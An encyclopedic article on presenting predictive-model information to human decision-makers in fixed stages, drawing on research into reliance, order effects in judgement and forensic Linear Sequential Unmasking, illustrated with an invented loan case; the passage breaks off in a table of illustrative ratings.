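# Sequential disclosure of model information to human decision-makers

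## What it means to disclose model information in stages

Sequential disclosure presents information about a predictive model to a decision-maker in a fixed order, one stage at a time, and the person considers each stage before the next appears. A predictive model is a program that has learned from past cases to estimate the outcome of new ones. A stage is one step in the sequence and the information it adds, such as a score, a chart or a table of errors. A gate is whatever must happen before the next stage opens. It may be a click, a delay of a few seconds, or a requirement that the person record a provisional judgement, which is an answer based on the evidence so far that they can revise later. The simplest alternative is a simultaneous display, which shows everything on one screen from the start.

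Whether to disclose model information in stages matters wherever a person makes the final decision, as in lending, medicine and forensic science. Few experiments have directly tested disclosing model information in a fixed order, and most of those are small. Much of the argument therefore draws on related research into how people weigh evidence and advice.

Krishnan and Hofmann (2021), in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, give one of the fullest descriptions of staged disclosure. They designed a screen for firearm examiners, who compare the marks on fired bullets and seldom have much training in statistics. The preferred version has six stages, running from a grid of similarity scores for whole bullets down to scans of the bullets' surfaces. Most stages appear only when the examiner ticks a check-box. The charts must appear one after another, but they need not be arranged in a row. Earlier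 stages stay on the screen so the examiner can look back at them.

### One loan application, stage by stage

In an invented example, a self-employed carpenter applies to a bank for £12,000 to buy a van. The loan officer first sees only the application: nine years in the same trade, an income of £30,000, and two missed credit-card payments last year. She thinks the business looks steady. Before she can go further, she must record her view, so she enters "grant, fairly sure".

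Once she enters her answer, the second stage shows her the model's score, a 62% chance of default. The bank's threshold is 50%, so the label beside the score reads "high risk". A prompt lets her keep or change her answer, and she changes it to "refuse, unsure".

The third stage breaks the score into factors. The average applicant has a predicted default chance of 20%. The carpenter's missed payments add 30 points, the size of the loan relative to his income adds 20, and his nine years in business subtract 8. The officer notices that the missed payments add the most to the score, and she knows from his letter that he missed both while in hospital, which the model's data doesn't include. After a short delay, she can click through to the fourth stage, the model's record on past loans. Of 230 earlier applicants labeled "high risk", 80 repaid in full. She grants the loan. The bank has logged her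 three answers, so it can see at which stage she changed her mind.

Researchers use shorter versions of this sequence to separate the effect of one piece of information from another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked participants to solve a puzzle alone, then showed them an AI system's answer, then its explanation, and let them revise their answer after each addition. Two-step versions are even more common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 had participants decide before seeing the advice. The review calls this protocol "sequential", but it guarantees only that people give their own answer before they see the model's.

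### Progressive disclosure and other near relations

Progressive disclosure shows a short version first and more detail when the user asks for it. It began in office computing. In 1981 Xerox introduced the Star, a workstation for professionals who had no interest in computers as such. *The Xerox Star* (Johnson, Roberts and colleagues, 1989) describes a rule that the system should hide detail from users "until they ask or need to see it". For example, the page layout form showed the settings for running headers only if the user had specified that the document would have them. In 1984 John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM blocked beginners from using a word processor's advanced functions, and the beginners learned basic typing faster. *Progressive Disclosure*, a July 2026 article by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, traces the pattern from that study through Apple's 1992 design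 guidelines to current AI products. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had already proposed it for explanations of AI systems, with each press of a button revealing more.

In progressive disclosure, users decide whether to see more, and many will stop at the first level, whereas in sequential disclosure the designer fixes the path and users must pass every stage before they reach the decision. Nielsen makes the same distinction and calls a fixed sequence of steps "staged disclosure", or a wizard, like the step-by-step dialogue that installs software.

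Current design advice for expert users tends to favor detail on demand. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recommends showing security analysts a simple confidence indicator by default, which they can expand to see the reasoning. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes systems that hide explanations until a clinician opens them, typically because the clinician disagrees with the AI. This saves time because agreement often needs no further discussion. But a clinician who makes the same mistake as the model sees no disagreement and so has no reason to open the explanation, which a fixed sequence would have shown anyway.

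A related difficulty is deciding what a designer may safely hide. Nielsen insists that anything critical to a decision, including risks, belongs on the first level, but he also advises that AI products give the answer first and the error bars on request. For a loan officer, the error bars are arguably a risk in his sense, so the two pieces of advice conflict. Sequential disclosure partly avoids this conflict because it delays the error rates but always shows them before she commits to a decision.

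Real interfaces often mix the patterns. The screen in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) shows an applicant's details, a predicted score and an explanation together, as a simultaneous display would, but a chat pane beside them adds a further explanation when the user's questions call for one. In selective disclosure, a less closely related approach, the system chooses case by case whether to show the model's prediction at all. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) treats that choice as something a system can learn from data on how people act with and without the prediction. Researchers also use the labels differently. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) use "progressive" for a workflow in which people generate and study three explanations one after another, which is closer to a sequence than to detail on demand.

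### What a stage can contain

The most basic item is the output, the model's result for one case. It may be a label ("high risk"), a score, a forecast of how much the applicant will repay, or a recommendation to refuse. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely the output is to be right. The carpenter's label has a confidence score of 62%. Another applicant could have the same label with a score of 97%, and an officer who saw only the labels would treat the two alike.

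Other items describe the model's record over many cases. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes. A confusion matrix is a table that counts each combination of prediction and outcome:

| | Model's label: high risk | Model's label: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower defaulted | 150 | 50 |
| Borrower repaid | 80 | 720 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right, here 870 of 1,000, or 87%. A rule that labelled everyone low risk would reach 80%, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. The false-positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model wrongly flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of defaulters it misses, here 50 of 200, or 25%. Neither rate shows how often a "high risk" label is correct. For that, the officer has to read down the first column, where 150 of 230 flagged borrowers defaulted, about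 65%. People easily confuse these figures, so whoever presents one of them at a given stage has to state which group it counts.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 applicants with a score near 62% will default. A calibration plot shows the observed default rate against the predicted probability, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. If only 45 of those 100 applicants defaulted, the point would fall below the diagonal, and the officer would have reason to discount the carpenter's score.

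Three further tools deal with the features, the pieces of information about an applicant that go into the model. Abarca and colleagues sort these tools into global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour as a whole, and local ones, which concern a single prediction. A partial dependence plot, which is global, shows how the predicted probability changes, on average, as one feature changes. For example, the curve might rise from 12% with no missed payments to 21% with one and 33% with two. Permutation feature importance, also global, shuffles one feature's values at random among the applicants and measures how far performance drops. If shuffling missed payments cuts accuracy from 87% to 79% and shuffling postcodes leaves it at 87%, the model depends heavily on missed payments and hardly at all on postcodes.

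SHAP values are local, which means they explain one prediction at a time. They split the difference between that prediction and the average one into a contribution from each feature. The officer's third stage, 20 + 30 + 20 − 8 = 62, was a SHAP explanation. Bars for SHAP values look much like bars for importance, but they also show whether each contribution is positive or negative. The tutorials in *CoAX* (2026) distinguish the two for lay readers. One kind of bar shows the importance the AI system assigns to each attribute, and the other shows how much each attribute pushes the prediction up or down. Both describe how the model calculates its predictions, so a large bar for missed payments doesn't prove that missing a payment causes default.

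A training-data description records which cases the model learned from, when and where the developers collected them, and whom they left out. The bank's model might have learned from loans granted to salaried customers between 2015 and 2022. That data would include few self-employed carpenters and no applicants the bank had turned away, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

### Two decisions and how to judge them

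The output, its confidence score and the SHAP values change with every applicant. The other items stay the same until someone retrains or retests the model, so an officer who reviews forty applications a day would see the same error rates forty times. Those items are more relevant to deciding whether the bank should use the model at all.

That second decision usually falls to someone else, such as a credit committee, and it comes up rarely. A wrong answer about the carpenter means losing one loan or one customer, while a wrong answer about the model affects every application it scores. The committee can therefore spend time on a longer sequence, and it needs different material. *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022) describes presentations to subject-matter experts who compare a new model with an existing one. One presentation relied on a table of standard metrics; another added annotated charts and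 examples in which the new model did worse than the old. Such examples are central for a committee, but they matter to the officer only if her applicant resembles them.

Researchers describe success in the first kind of decision in terms of reliance, meaning whether a person acts on the model's output. Raees and Papangelis separate reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means following the output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The terms have roots in older research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes that research as studying how a "judge" decides what to do with a suggestion from an "advisor".

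Cohen and colleagues define two measures. Agreement with correct outputs is the share of the model's correct outputs that the person accepts. Error recovery is the share of its wrong outputs that the person rejects and replaces with the right answer. Suppose the officer works through 100 past applications, and the model is right on 87 of them. She accepts 80 of the 87 correct labels (92% agreement) and overturns 4 of the 13 wrong ones (31% error recovery). She ends with 84 right answers, three fewer than the model would have had alone. Because there are only two labels, every wrong output she fails to correct is a case of overreliance. If there were five risk bands, she could also reject a wrong band and pick another wrong one, which would be a failure of error recovery but not overreliance.

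Without a provisional judgement, it is unclear whether an officer who ends up agreeing with the model followed its advice or already held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for cases where only one of the first answer and the advice is correct. If a person starts with the right answer and receives wrong advice, keeping the answer counts as correct self-reliance and switching counts as over-reliance. If a person starts with the wrong answer and receives right advice, switching counts as correct AI reliance and keeping the answer counts as incorrect self-reliance. Over-reliance is narrower here than in ordinary use because it excludes people who shared the model's error before seeing its advice.

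### The hope and the worry

Staging is meant partly to help readers pay attention. Krishnan and Hofmann argue that several charts and scores shown at once compete for a reader's limited mental capacity, and that each gets proper thought when they are shown one at a time. On a crowded screen, the officer could read the 62% and skip the error rates. Staging is also meant to make readers compare the score with their own first impression. If the officer has written "grant, fairly sure" and the score then contradicts her, she has to settle the disagreement, and a later stage may show her why it arose.

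The most obvious worry is that staging takes time. An extra ninety seconds on each of forty applications takes an hour of the officer's day, and she may respond by clicking through the gates without reading. Staging also doesn't remove the mental load altogether. By Krishnan and Hofmann's own account, each stage adds to the conclusions a person already has to keep in mind, so the load is heaviest at the last stage, when the person must decide.

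The order itself may also do harm. Research on judgement has long examined order effects, which are differences in the final judgement caused only by the order in which people saw the same evidence. An officer who sees the 62% first may read the two missed payments as confirming it. A colleague who reads the application first and commits to a view may treat the score as an objection to explain away. Although both end up seeing the same facts, one could approve the carpenter's van loan and the other refuse it.

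## What research on judgement says about taking evidence in steps

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people combine evidence that arrives in pieces. They worked with mock trials, gambles, diamonds and coloured beads rather than predictive models, so their findings apply only by analogy to an interface that reveals model information in stages. Taking evidence in steps made people more accurate in one series of experiments, but in many others it made their final answers depend on the order of the evidence.

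### Estimating a value one cue at a time

The strongest evidence in favour of steps comes from *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* (Luan, Schooler and Tan, 2020), which studied jewellers, car salespeople and students. It compared two ways of estimating a value from two cues, which are facts that help to predict it. In the simultaneous procedure, people saw both cues and gave one estimate. In the sequential procedure, they gave an estimate from the first cue, then saw the second and gave a final estimate.

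The first two studies recruited 49 jewellers and 49 car salespeople in Singapore. The jewellers, who had about 17 years' experience on average, priced real diamonds from their carat weight and colour grade. The salespeople estimated the fuel economy of real cars from horsepower and number of cylinders. Each person judged 50 items under each procedure and learned the true value after every one. Luan and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's estimates and the true values, so a jeweller who overpriced every stone by $1,000 could still get a perfect score.

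Three of the four professional groups did better when they received the cues in steps, by a moderately large margin. The jewellers in the second study gained almost nothing, perhaps because they were already very accurate and had little room to improve. Across all 98 people, those who did worst with simultaneous cues gained most from steps (r = −0.69). Part of that correlation is an artefact. Each person's gain is their sequential score minus their simultaneous score, so anyone who scored low by chance with simultaneous cues will seem to have gained more.

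The third study avoids this problem because each participant used only one procedure. It randomly assigned 145 students, who knew little about diamonds or cars, to a procedure and fined them for errors. Students who worked in steps scored about 0.07 higher on the correlation scale when the order was fixed, and about 0.08 higher when they chose which cue to see first. These students did about as well as the first study's professionals did with both cues at once. The comparison slightly favours the students, because they had 30 practice items and 100 scored ones, all with feedback, while the professionals had ten practice items and two blocks of 50.

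A fourth study, with 192 students in China, tested whether the order of the cues matters. A diamond's weight correlates strongly with its price (0.83), while colour on its own hardly correlates with it (0.01). Students who saw the cues one at a time were more accurate than students who saw both together, but only if they saw the weight first.

Luan and colleagues attribute the gain to how hard the cues are to combine. Weight and colour together predict a diamond's price very well, but the formula multiplies powers of the two, which few people can do in their heads. For a 0.61-carat stone of colour grade F, the formula gives $3,789. People who see both cues at once tend to weight and add them, even though carats and colour grades are on different scales. People who work in steps can guess $3,500 from the weight, then add $300 because the colour is better than average, for a total of $3,800.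 Further analysis suggested that steps helped mainly by making people more consistent from one stone to the next. Seeing the weight alone may also protect people from the dilution effect, a tendency to underuse a strong cue when a weak one appears beside it.

A loan officer's task differs from the students' in important ways. The students learned the right answer within seconds, while a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. The students also had only two cues, while a staged interface may have five or six. The sequential procedure also required two estimates per item instead of one, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of staggering the cues from the benefit of committing to a first answer.

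### The belief-adjustment model

In the diamond task both cues described the same stone, and neither argued against the other. Much of the research on order effects concerns evidence that conflicts, as when an applicant's steady income suggests he will repay and a model's score suggests he won't. The standard account is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. A person starts with a current belief, called the anchor, and moves it up or down as each item arrives:

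Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before that item. The term s(xₖ) is the strength of the new item, from −1 for the most damaging evidence to +1 for the most favourable. R is the reference point against which the person judges that strength, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment.

The order effect occurs because the weight given to each piece of evidence, wₖ, depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. For negative evidence, wₖ is proportional to Sₖ₋₁, so the same evidence lowers a confident person's belief more than a doubtful person's. For positive evidence, wₖ is proportional to 1 − Sₖ₋₁, so the doubtful person's belief moves more. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the larger the anchor (the current belief), the greater the impact of the same disconfirming information.

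Suppose the loan officer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the carpenter will repay. She receives one piece of good news with a strength of +0.6 and one piece of bad news with a strength of −0.6. R is 0 and both constants of proportionality are 1.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Good news first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Bad news first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

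The same two facts leave her leaning towards refusal in one order and towards approval in the other. This is a recency effect, in which the latest evidence has the most influence. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which the earliest evidence has the most influence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, produces neither effect. Suppose the good news is four times as likely if the carpenter will repay as if he won't, and the bad news is four times as likely if he won't repay as if he will. Bayes' rule also takes the officer from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 after the first item, but the second item returns her to 0.5 in either order.

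With both constants at 1 and R at 0, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting point. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With two weak items of +0.2 and −0.2, it would be only 0.04, so the model predicts a large order effect mainly when strong pieces of evidence conflict. Order makes no difference if both items are favourable. For example, items of +0.6 and +0.3 take the officer from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order.

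*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993) tested these predictions. It found recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the items were further apart in value. Training participants to understand the task and assess the evidence did not remove the effect. But when the same people judged several pairs of items, recency depended on how far apart the two items were in value, even if both pointed the same way, which the model doesn't predict. A designer therefore can't assume that the order of two favourable stages doesn't matter if one is much stronger than the other.

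The reference point R also explains why weak evidence in favour of something can lower people's opinion of it. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a version of the model in which people expect evidence to reach a minimum strength and treat anything weaker as bad news. A credit committee that expected 95% accuracy might think less of a model after learning that it scored 87%, even if that was better than the bank's existing method.

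Recency also appears when people have money at stake and the evidence stays in view. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed participants eight beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box that held mostly blue or mostly green beads. After each bead, participants stated the probability that the box was the blue one, and the payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. They gave later beads more weight, and they changed their estimates more when a bead contradicted their current belief. Every bead stayed on the screen, so they hadn't forgotten the earlier ones.

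Ashinoff and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Bayes' rule in which the previous belief loses some of its weight at every update. If the belief keeps 88% of its weight each time, a value they used in simulations, the first of eight beads has about 41% as much influence as the last. They suggest that this discounting may be sensible when people are unsure exactly what they believed before.

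Practice with feedback doesn't reliably help either. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* reports three experiments in which people classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and ID, presented one after the other. Although people learned from a series of examples with feedback, they still gave too much weight to whichever came last.

### Answering at every step or only at the end

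Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished two ways of responding to a sequence of evidence. In step-by-step responding, people state their belief after each item. In end-of-sequence responding, they see the items in order but state their belief only after the last. An interface that asks for a provisional judgement at each gate uses the step-by-step method, while one whose gates need only a click or a short wait is closer to the end-of-sequence method.

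For short, simple tasks with conflicting evidence, the model predicts recency when people answer at every step and primacy when they answer at the end. When they answer at the end, people anchor on the first item and make a single, insufficient adjustment for all the rest. For complex tasks, the model predicts recency in both cases, because holding all the evidence in mind is hard and people update their belief as they go, even if they are asked to answer only at the end. The model predicts no order effect when people answer step by step and every item supports the same conclusion.

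An experiment with mock jurors confirmed one of these predictions and contradicted another. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other after each set of four. In the first group, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 if the prosecution came last and 0.48 if the defence did, and verdicts also differed with the order. In the second group, order made no significant difference, although the model predicts a recency effect in a task this complex.

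Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a whole set of evidence at once build a coherent story from it, which makes the order of the evidence matter less. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. Their final ratings averaged 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did. The gap was not statistically significant, but it went in the same direction as before, so a study of this size can't rule out a smaller recency effect.

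Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of guilt their ratings implied. Step-by-step answers stayed close to these predictions, but people who judged whole sets with the defence last put the probability of guilt at 0.50 when their own ratings implied 0.63. However, each step-by-step prediction started from the person's previous answer, so small errors in the same direction could still add up over eight pieces of evidence. The case had no known right answer, so the study can't show which group was more accurate.

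People differ widely in how they respond to evidence given in steps, and averages can obscure this. Sarnoff, in a working paper, found that the order of signals affected only about a third of participants, because these participants overreacted to signals that conflicted with earlier ones. Beliefs formed in sequence also tended to become more extreme. Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2022), in *Belief adjustment*, paid participants according to their stated beliefs as signals arrived one by one, and found that people left their beliefs unchanged for periods between adjustments. A bank that logs the same answer at three stages therefore can't tell whether the officer weighed the new information and kept her view or never reconsidered it.

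A committee deciding whether to adopt a model faces a similar risk when it reads test results in sequence. In *Time for an update*, Schreiner and colleagues (2024) showed people series of invented study results about psychological hypotheses. Participants gave the most recent study more weight than the earlier ones. A committee that reads four validation reports in date order might likewise give the last one the most weight, even if the second had the largest sample.

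### How an early leaning colours later evidence

The belief-adjustment model assumes that an item of evidence has the same strength wherever it appears, and that only its weight changes. Research on predecisional information distortion challenges that assumption. Once people begin to favour one option, they tend to read new information as supporting it. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews the evidence and describes a demonstration in which two apartments both had "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", and people rated that feature as favouring the apartment they already preferred.

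Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013) measured the effect in risky choices. In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, they asked 431 students to choose between pairs of options, such as two gambles or two medical treatments. The students learned five facts about each pair, one at a time, and rated which option each fact favoured on a nine-point scale before seeing the next. The first fact strongly favoured one option, and the fourth strongly favoured the other. The researchers randomly swapped these two, so everyone saw the same facts but some started with one that favoured the opposite option. Another 84 students rated the same facts without making a choice, to show how people read them when they have no favourite.

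Students chose a given option 65% of the time when the first fact favoured it and 38% of the time when the first fact favoured its rival. Their ratings of the later facts shifted towards the early favourite by an average of 0.41 points on a nine-point scale. This shift was small, but it accounted for about half of the effect of order on the final choice. DeKay reports that changing the order typically moves choices by 20 to 30 percentage points in such studies.

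Distortion is hard to remove. According to DeKay, paying people to be accurate doesn't eliminate it. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, distortion fell by about 40% over four similar decisions, but the first fact influenced the final choice as much in the last decision as in the first. Students who suspected they were biased did not reduce their distortion any faster. In a further experiment, the order of items still affected choices when the researchers removed the questions between them, so recording interim judgements was not the cause.

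In a study that DeKay describes, distortion disappeared when people examined detailed descriptions of the options' attributes, and of the levels each attribute could take, before they began to choose. This was probably because they had already decided how good or bad each level was. A bank could try the same approach by having its committee agree on an acceptable false-positive rate before anyone sees the model's results. A member who already liked the model would then find it harder to dismiss a rate of 10% as low.

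Keeping earlier stages on the screen, as Krishnan and Hofmann recommend, has mixed effects. In a second experiment by Miller and colleagues, distortion was more than three times as large when earlier facts stayed visible, apparently because rereading them strengthened the early preference. But the first fact did not influence final choices any more than before. Miller and colleagues suggest that people reconsidered the facts once they could see them all together, though their data only partly support this.

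People's estimates can also shift towards a number they see early, an effect called anchoring. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), some people saw an arbitrary number before the information they needed, and others saw it afterwards. Estimates moved 51% of the distance from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came last. The paper reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, but its figures imply nearly 0.8.

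*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) extends the argument to people who read machine-learning models written as lists of rules, and predicts that they will favour the rules at the top. It also describes an experiment in which an interface removed an order effect by rearranging documents. A version that addressed anchoring instead did not remove the order effect.

These findings point towards primacy, while the beads and the mock trial pointed towards recency. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* offers a partial explanation. People interpret a later item to fit an earlier one if the two are compatible, but if they obviously conflict, people may read the later item as more opposed than it really is. On this account, a mildly worrying calibration plot would have little effect on an officer who had decided to approve a loan, while a score of 97% would make her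 overreact. It is still unknown how large the contradiction must be to produce recency, and the fourth fact in the gambling experiment contradicted the first quite strongly without doing so.

The amount of attention each item receives may also matter. DeKay notes that some studies of physicians found a recency effect or no order effect. In those studies, the early symptoms were presented as a group of three followed by one question, while the later, conflicting symptoms were presented separately, with two or three questions each. If the questions gave the later symptoms more influence, a designer who adds prompts to one stage may give that stage more weight without meaning to.

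### Fast and slow thinking

Designers usually justify staging with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Someone who sees a "high risk" label may accept it at once, and a gate gives them a chance to think it over. The theory therefore predicts that a pause or a required answer will help people who would otherwise act on a first impression they could have corrected.

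The distinction between fast and slow thinking doesn't predict which stage should come first, how many stages there should be, or whether slower thinking will lead to a better answer. People can use extra time to find reasons for a view they already hold. In the distortion experiments, participants considered and rated each fact separately before moving on, much as users of a staged interface do, and they were still biased. DeKay attributes distortion partly to automatic processes that make a person's beliefs fit together and partly to a deliberate effort to reach a coherent view, so it doesn't belong neatly to either kind of thinking.

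Reflection may still be related to order effects. Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017), in *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, compared ordinary probability models, in which order makes no difference, with models based on the mathematics of quantum theory, in which it can. As people became familiar with a task, the ordinary models described their judgements better. The best-fitting model also varied with people's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. This links thinking style to the way people combine evidence, but it doesn't show that making someone pause will change their style.

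### When steps should help or harm

Presenting evidence in steps is most likely to help when a person must combine a few separate facts into an estimate, does this poorly unaided, and sees the most informative fact first. In a staged interface, that fact may be the applicant's record or the model's score. However, showing the score first can influence how the officer interprets everything else. Linear Sequential Unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, addresses the same concern by having examiners study the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample.

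Steps are riskier when a later stage repeats an earlier one in a different form. Unlike the diamond's colour, a SHAP explanation adds no new evidence about the applicant, because it only breaks down a score the officer has already seen. Suppose she puts the carpenter's chance of repaying at 0.7, and the score counts as evidence of −0.5. In the belief-adjustment model, her belief falls to 0.35. If she then treats the bar for missed payments as another −0.5, it falls to about 0.18, although she has learned nothing more about his chances. An explanation should change her mind only if it gives her a reason to trust the score more or less, as it did when she knew that he had missed the payments while in hospital.

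The other main danger is strong, conflicting evidence at the last stage, especially if the officer has given an answer at every earlier stage. In the invented loan case, she approved the carpenter straight after reading how many "high risk" applicants had repaid. She might have refused if she had seen that figure earlier and the score last. A designer could reduce the risk by showing all the stages together at the end and asking for a fresh judgement of the whole case. The mock trial and the gambling experiment both partly support this idea, but neither used model information.

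Experienced users may gain the least from sequential disclosure. The most accurate jewellers did no better when they took evidence in steps, and in the experiments on conflicting evidence, recency effects persisted despite training and feedback. If a loan officer already combines an application and a score well, staged disclosure could therefore make them slower and more sensitive to the order of the stages without making them more accurate.

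## Choosing the order of the stages

Forensic science has the most developed procedure for deciding what people should see first, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E). Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published it in 2021 for people who examine fingerprints, crime scenes and bodies. It deals with crime evidence rather than predictive models, but fingerprint examiners often work from a list of candidates that a computer has ranked, much as loan officers work from a score.

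### From the evidence to the suspect

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly concluded with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint linked to the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways bias could have entered the examination. A database search had picked out Mayfield's print, and such searches produce rankings that can influence whoever checks them. The examiners compared his print side by side with the one from the scene without first analysing each alone. They also knew that he was on an FBI watch list, and those who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

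An earlier procedure, sequential unmasking, addressed the side-by-side comparison by requiring examiners to analyse the mark from the crime scene and write down what they saw before they looked at the suspect's sample. They could then revise their analysis freely, as long as they documented each change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, therefore limits revisions. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it.

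Another option is to restrict revisions according to how confident the examiner was at the start. Examiners record their confidence with each judgement and can easily revise a tentative one later. If they want to reverse a judgement they had called certain, either a colleague who doesn't know their view reviews it or the laboratory forbids the change. A bank could similarly require a second opinion when an officer reverses a "fairly sure" answer, as the loan officer did after she saw the score.

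LSU-E extends the idea to work that involves no comparison, such as an autopsy. The examiner starts with the evidence, and three criteria determine the order of everything else. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, illustrates why the first item matters with an ambiguous symbol between an "A" and a "14". People who start from the A read it as a B, while people who start from the 14 often read it as a 13. *Justice at Risk?* describes research that found a similar effect in crime scene investigators, who interpreted a scene differently depending on whether they had first heard it was a suicide or a violent death.

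### The three criteria

Biasing power is how strongly an item pushes people towards a particular conclusion. *Operation makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2023) gives an example from a 2018 cargo plane crash in Nepal that killed two crew members. Before the dental examination, a colleague told the forensic dentist that one of the men had lost an upper right back tooth. The dentist found the gap in one man's mouth and presumed this settled the identification. The department's rules still required a full examination of both bodies, which showed that the other man had lost an upper tooth on the left. Neither family had dental records, and a distressed relative could easily confuse left and right. The team discarded the clue and identified the men from their physical features and belongings.

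Objectivity is the extent to which different people would interpret an item the same way. Dahal and colleagues rank a photograph of the teeth as more objective than a dentist's chart of them. Dror advises detectives to watch camera footage before they read eyewitness statements.

Relevance is how essential an item is to the task. To identify a body from its teeth, an examiner needs to know what fillings the person had and what they were made of. A history of gum disease matters less and can come later. Dahal and colleagues would leave out tooth bleaching.

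Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet, on which a case manager or examiner rates each item from 1 to 5. Low ratings are better, so the worksheet's examples use "subjectivity" and "irrelevance" in place of objectivity and relevance. Items with high ratings come later, if at all. The suggested ratings are judgements informed by experiments:

| Forensic item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
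|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Results of a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The database search is the closest parallel to a predictive model's output. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend that a second analyst run the search, shuffle the candidates and remove their scores. The examiner compares the prints and reaches a decision, then sees the rankings and must justify any change. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) describe an experiment with shuffled lists that supports withholding the rankings at first. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and called it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

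LSU-E works best when it is applied before information reaches the analyst, according to *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, the US research centre that funded the worksheet. In a laboratory, a colleague has to hold the information back, but a staged interface can do this automatically.

### When the criteria disagree

Experienced people can disagree about the right order. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse. The file held a video of the police interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. Nineteen would have started with the transcript and then watched the video, while 16 preferred the reverse. Both groups left the suspect's statement until last.

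Respondents who started with the video called it the original and most accurate record. Some of the others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Otgaar and colleagues think LSU-E favours the video, but one of its criteria is biasing power, which is what these respondents were worried about. The respondents disagreed more about which risk was greater than about the aim.

The conflict is sharper in the autopsy of George Floyd, whom a police officer killed in 2020. The pathologist declined to watch the widely circulated video of the death before the examination, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, object that an investigation of a sudden death in custody starts from its circumstances, and that nobody should hide them at any stage. On their view, information can be so relevant that the risk of bias is no reason to postpone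 it.

Freeman and Strömmer also suggest a way to find which details actually cause bias. Investigators imagine the same events with different people, for instance a large man kneeling on the neck of a slight, handcuffed woman. If their conclusion changes although the physical facts haven't, the identities were influencing it. A bank could ask its officers whether they would decide the carpenter's case differently if the same financial record had another name on it.

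### Applying the criteria to the loan case

The ratings below extend the worksheet to the carpenter's loan. They are illustrative and don't come from Dror, Kukucka or any experiment. As before, 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Model or case information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case data: income, trade, missed payments | 2 | 3 | 1 | This is the evidence itself, though officers may read it differently |
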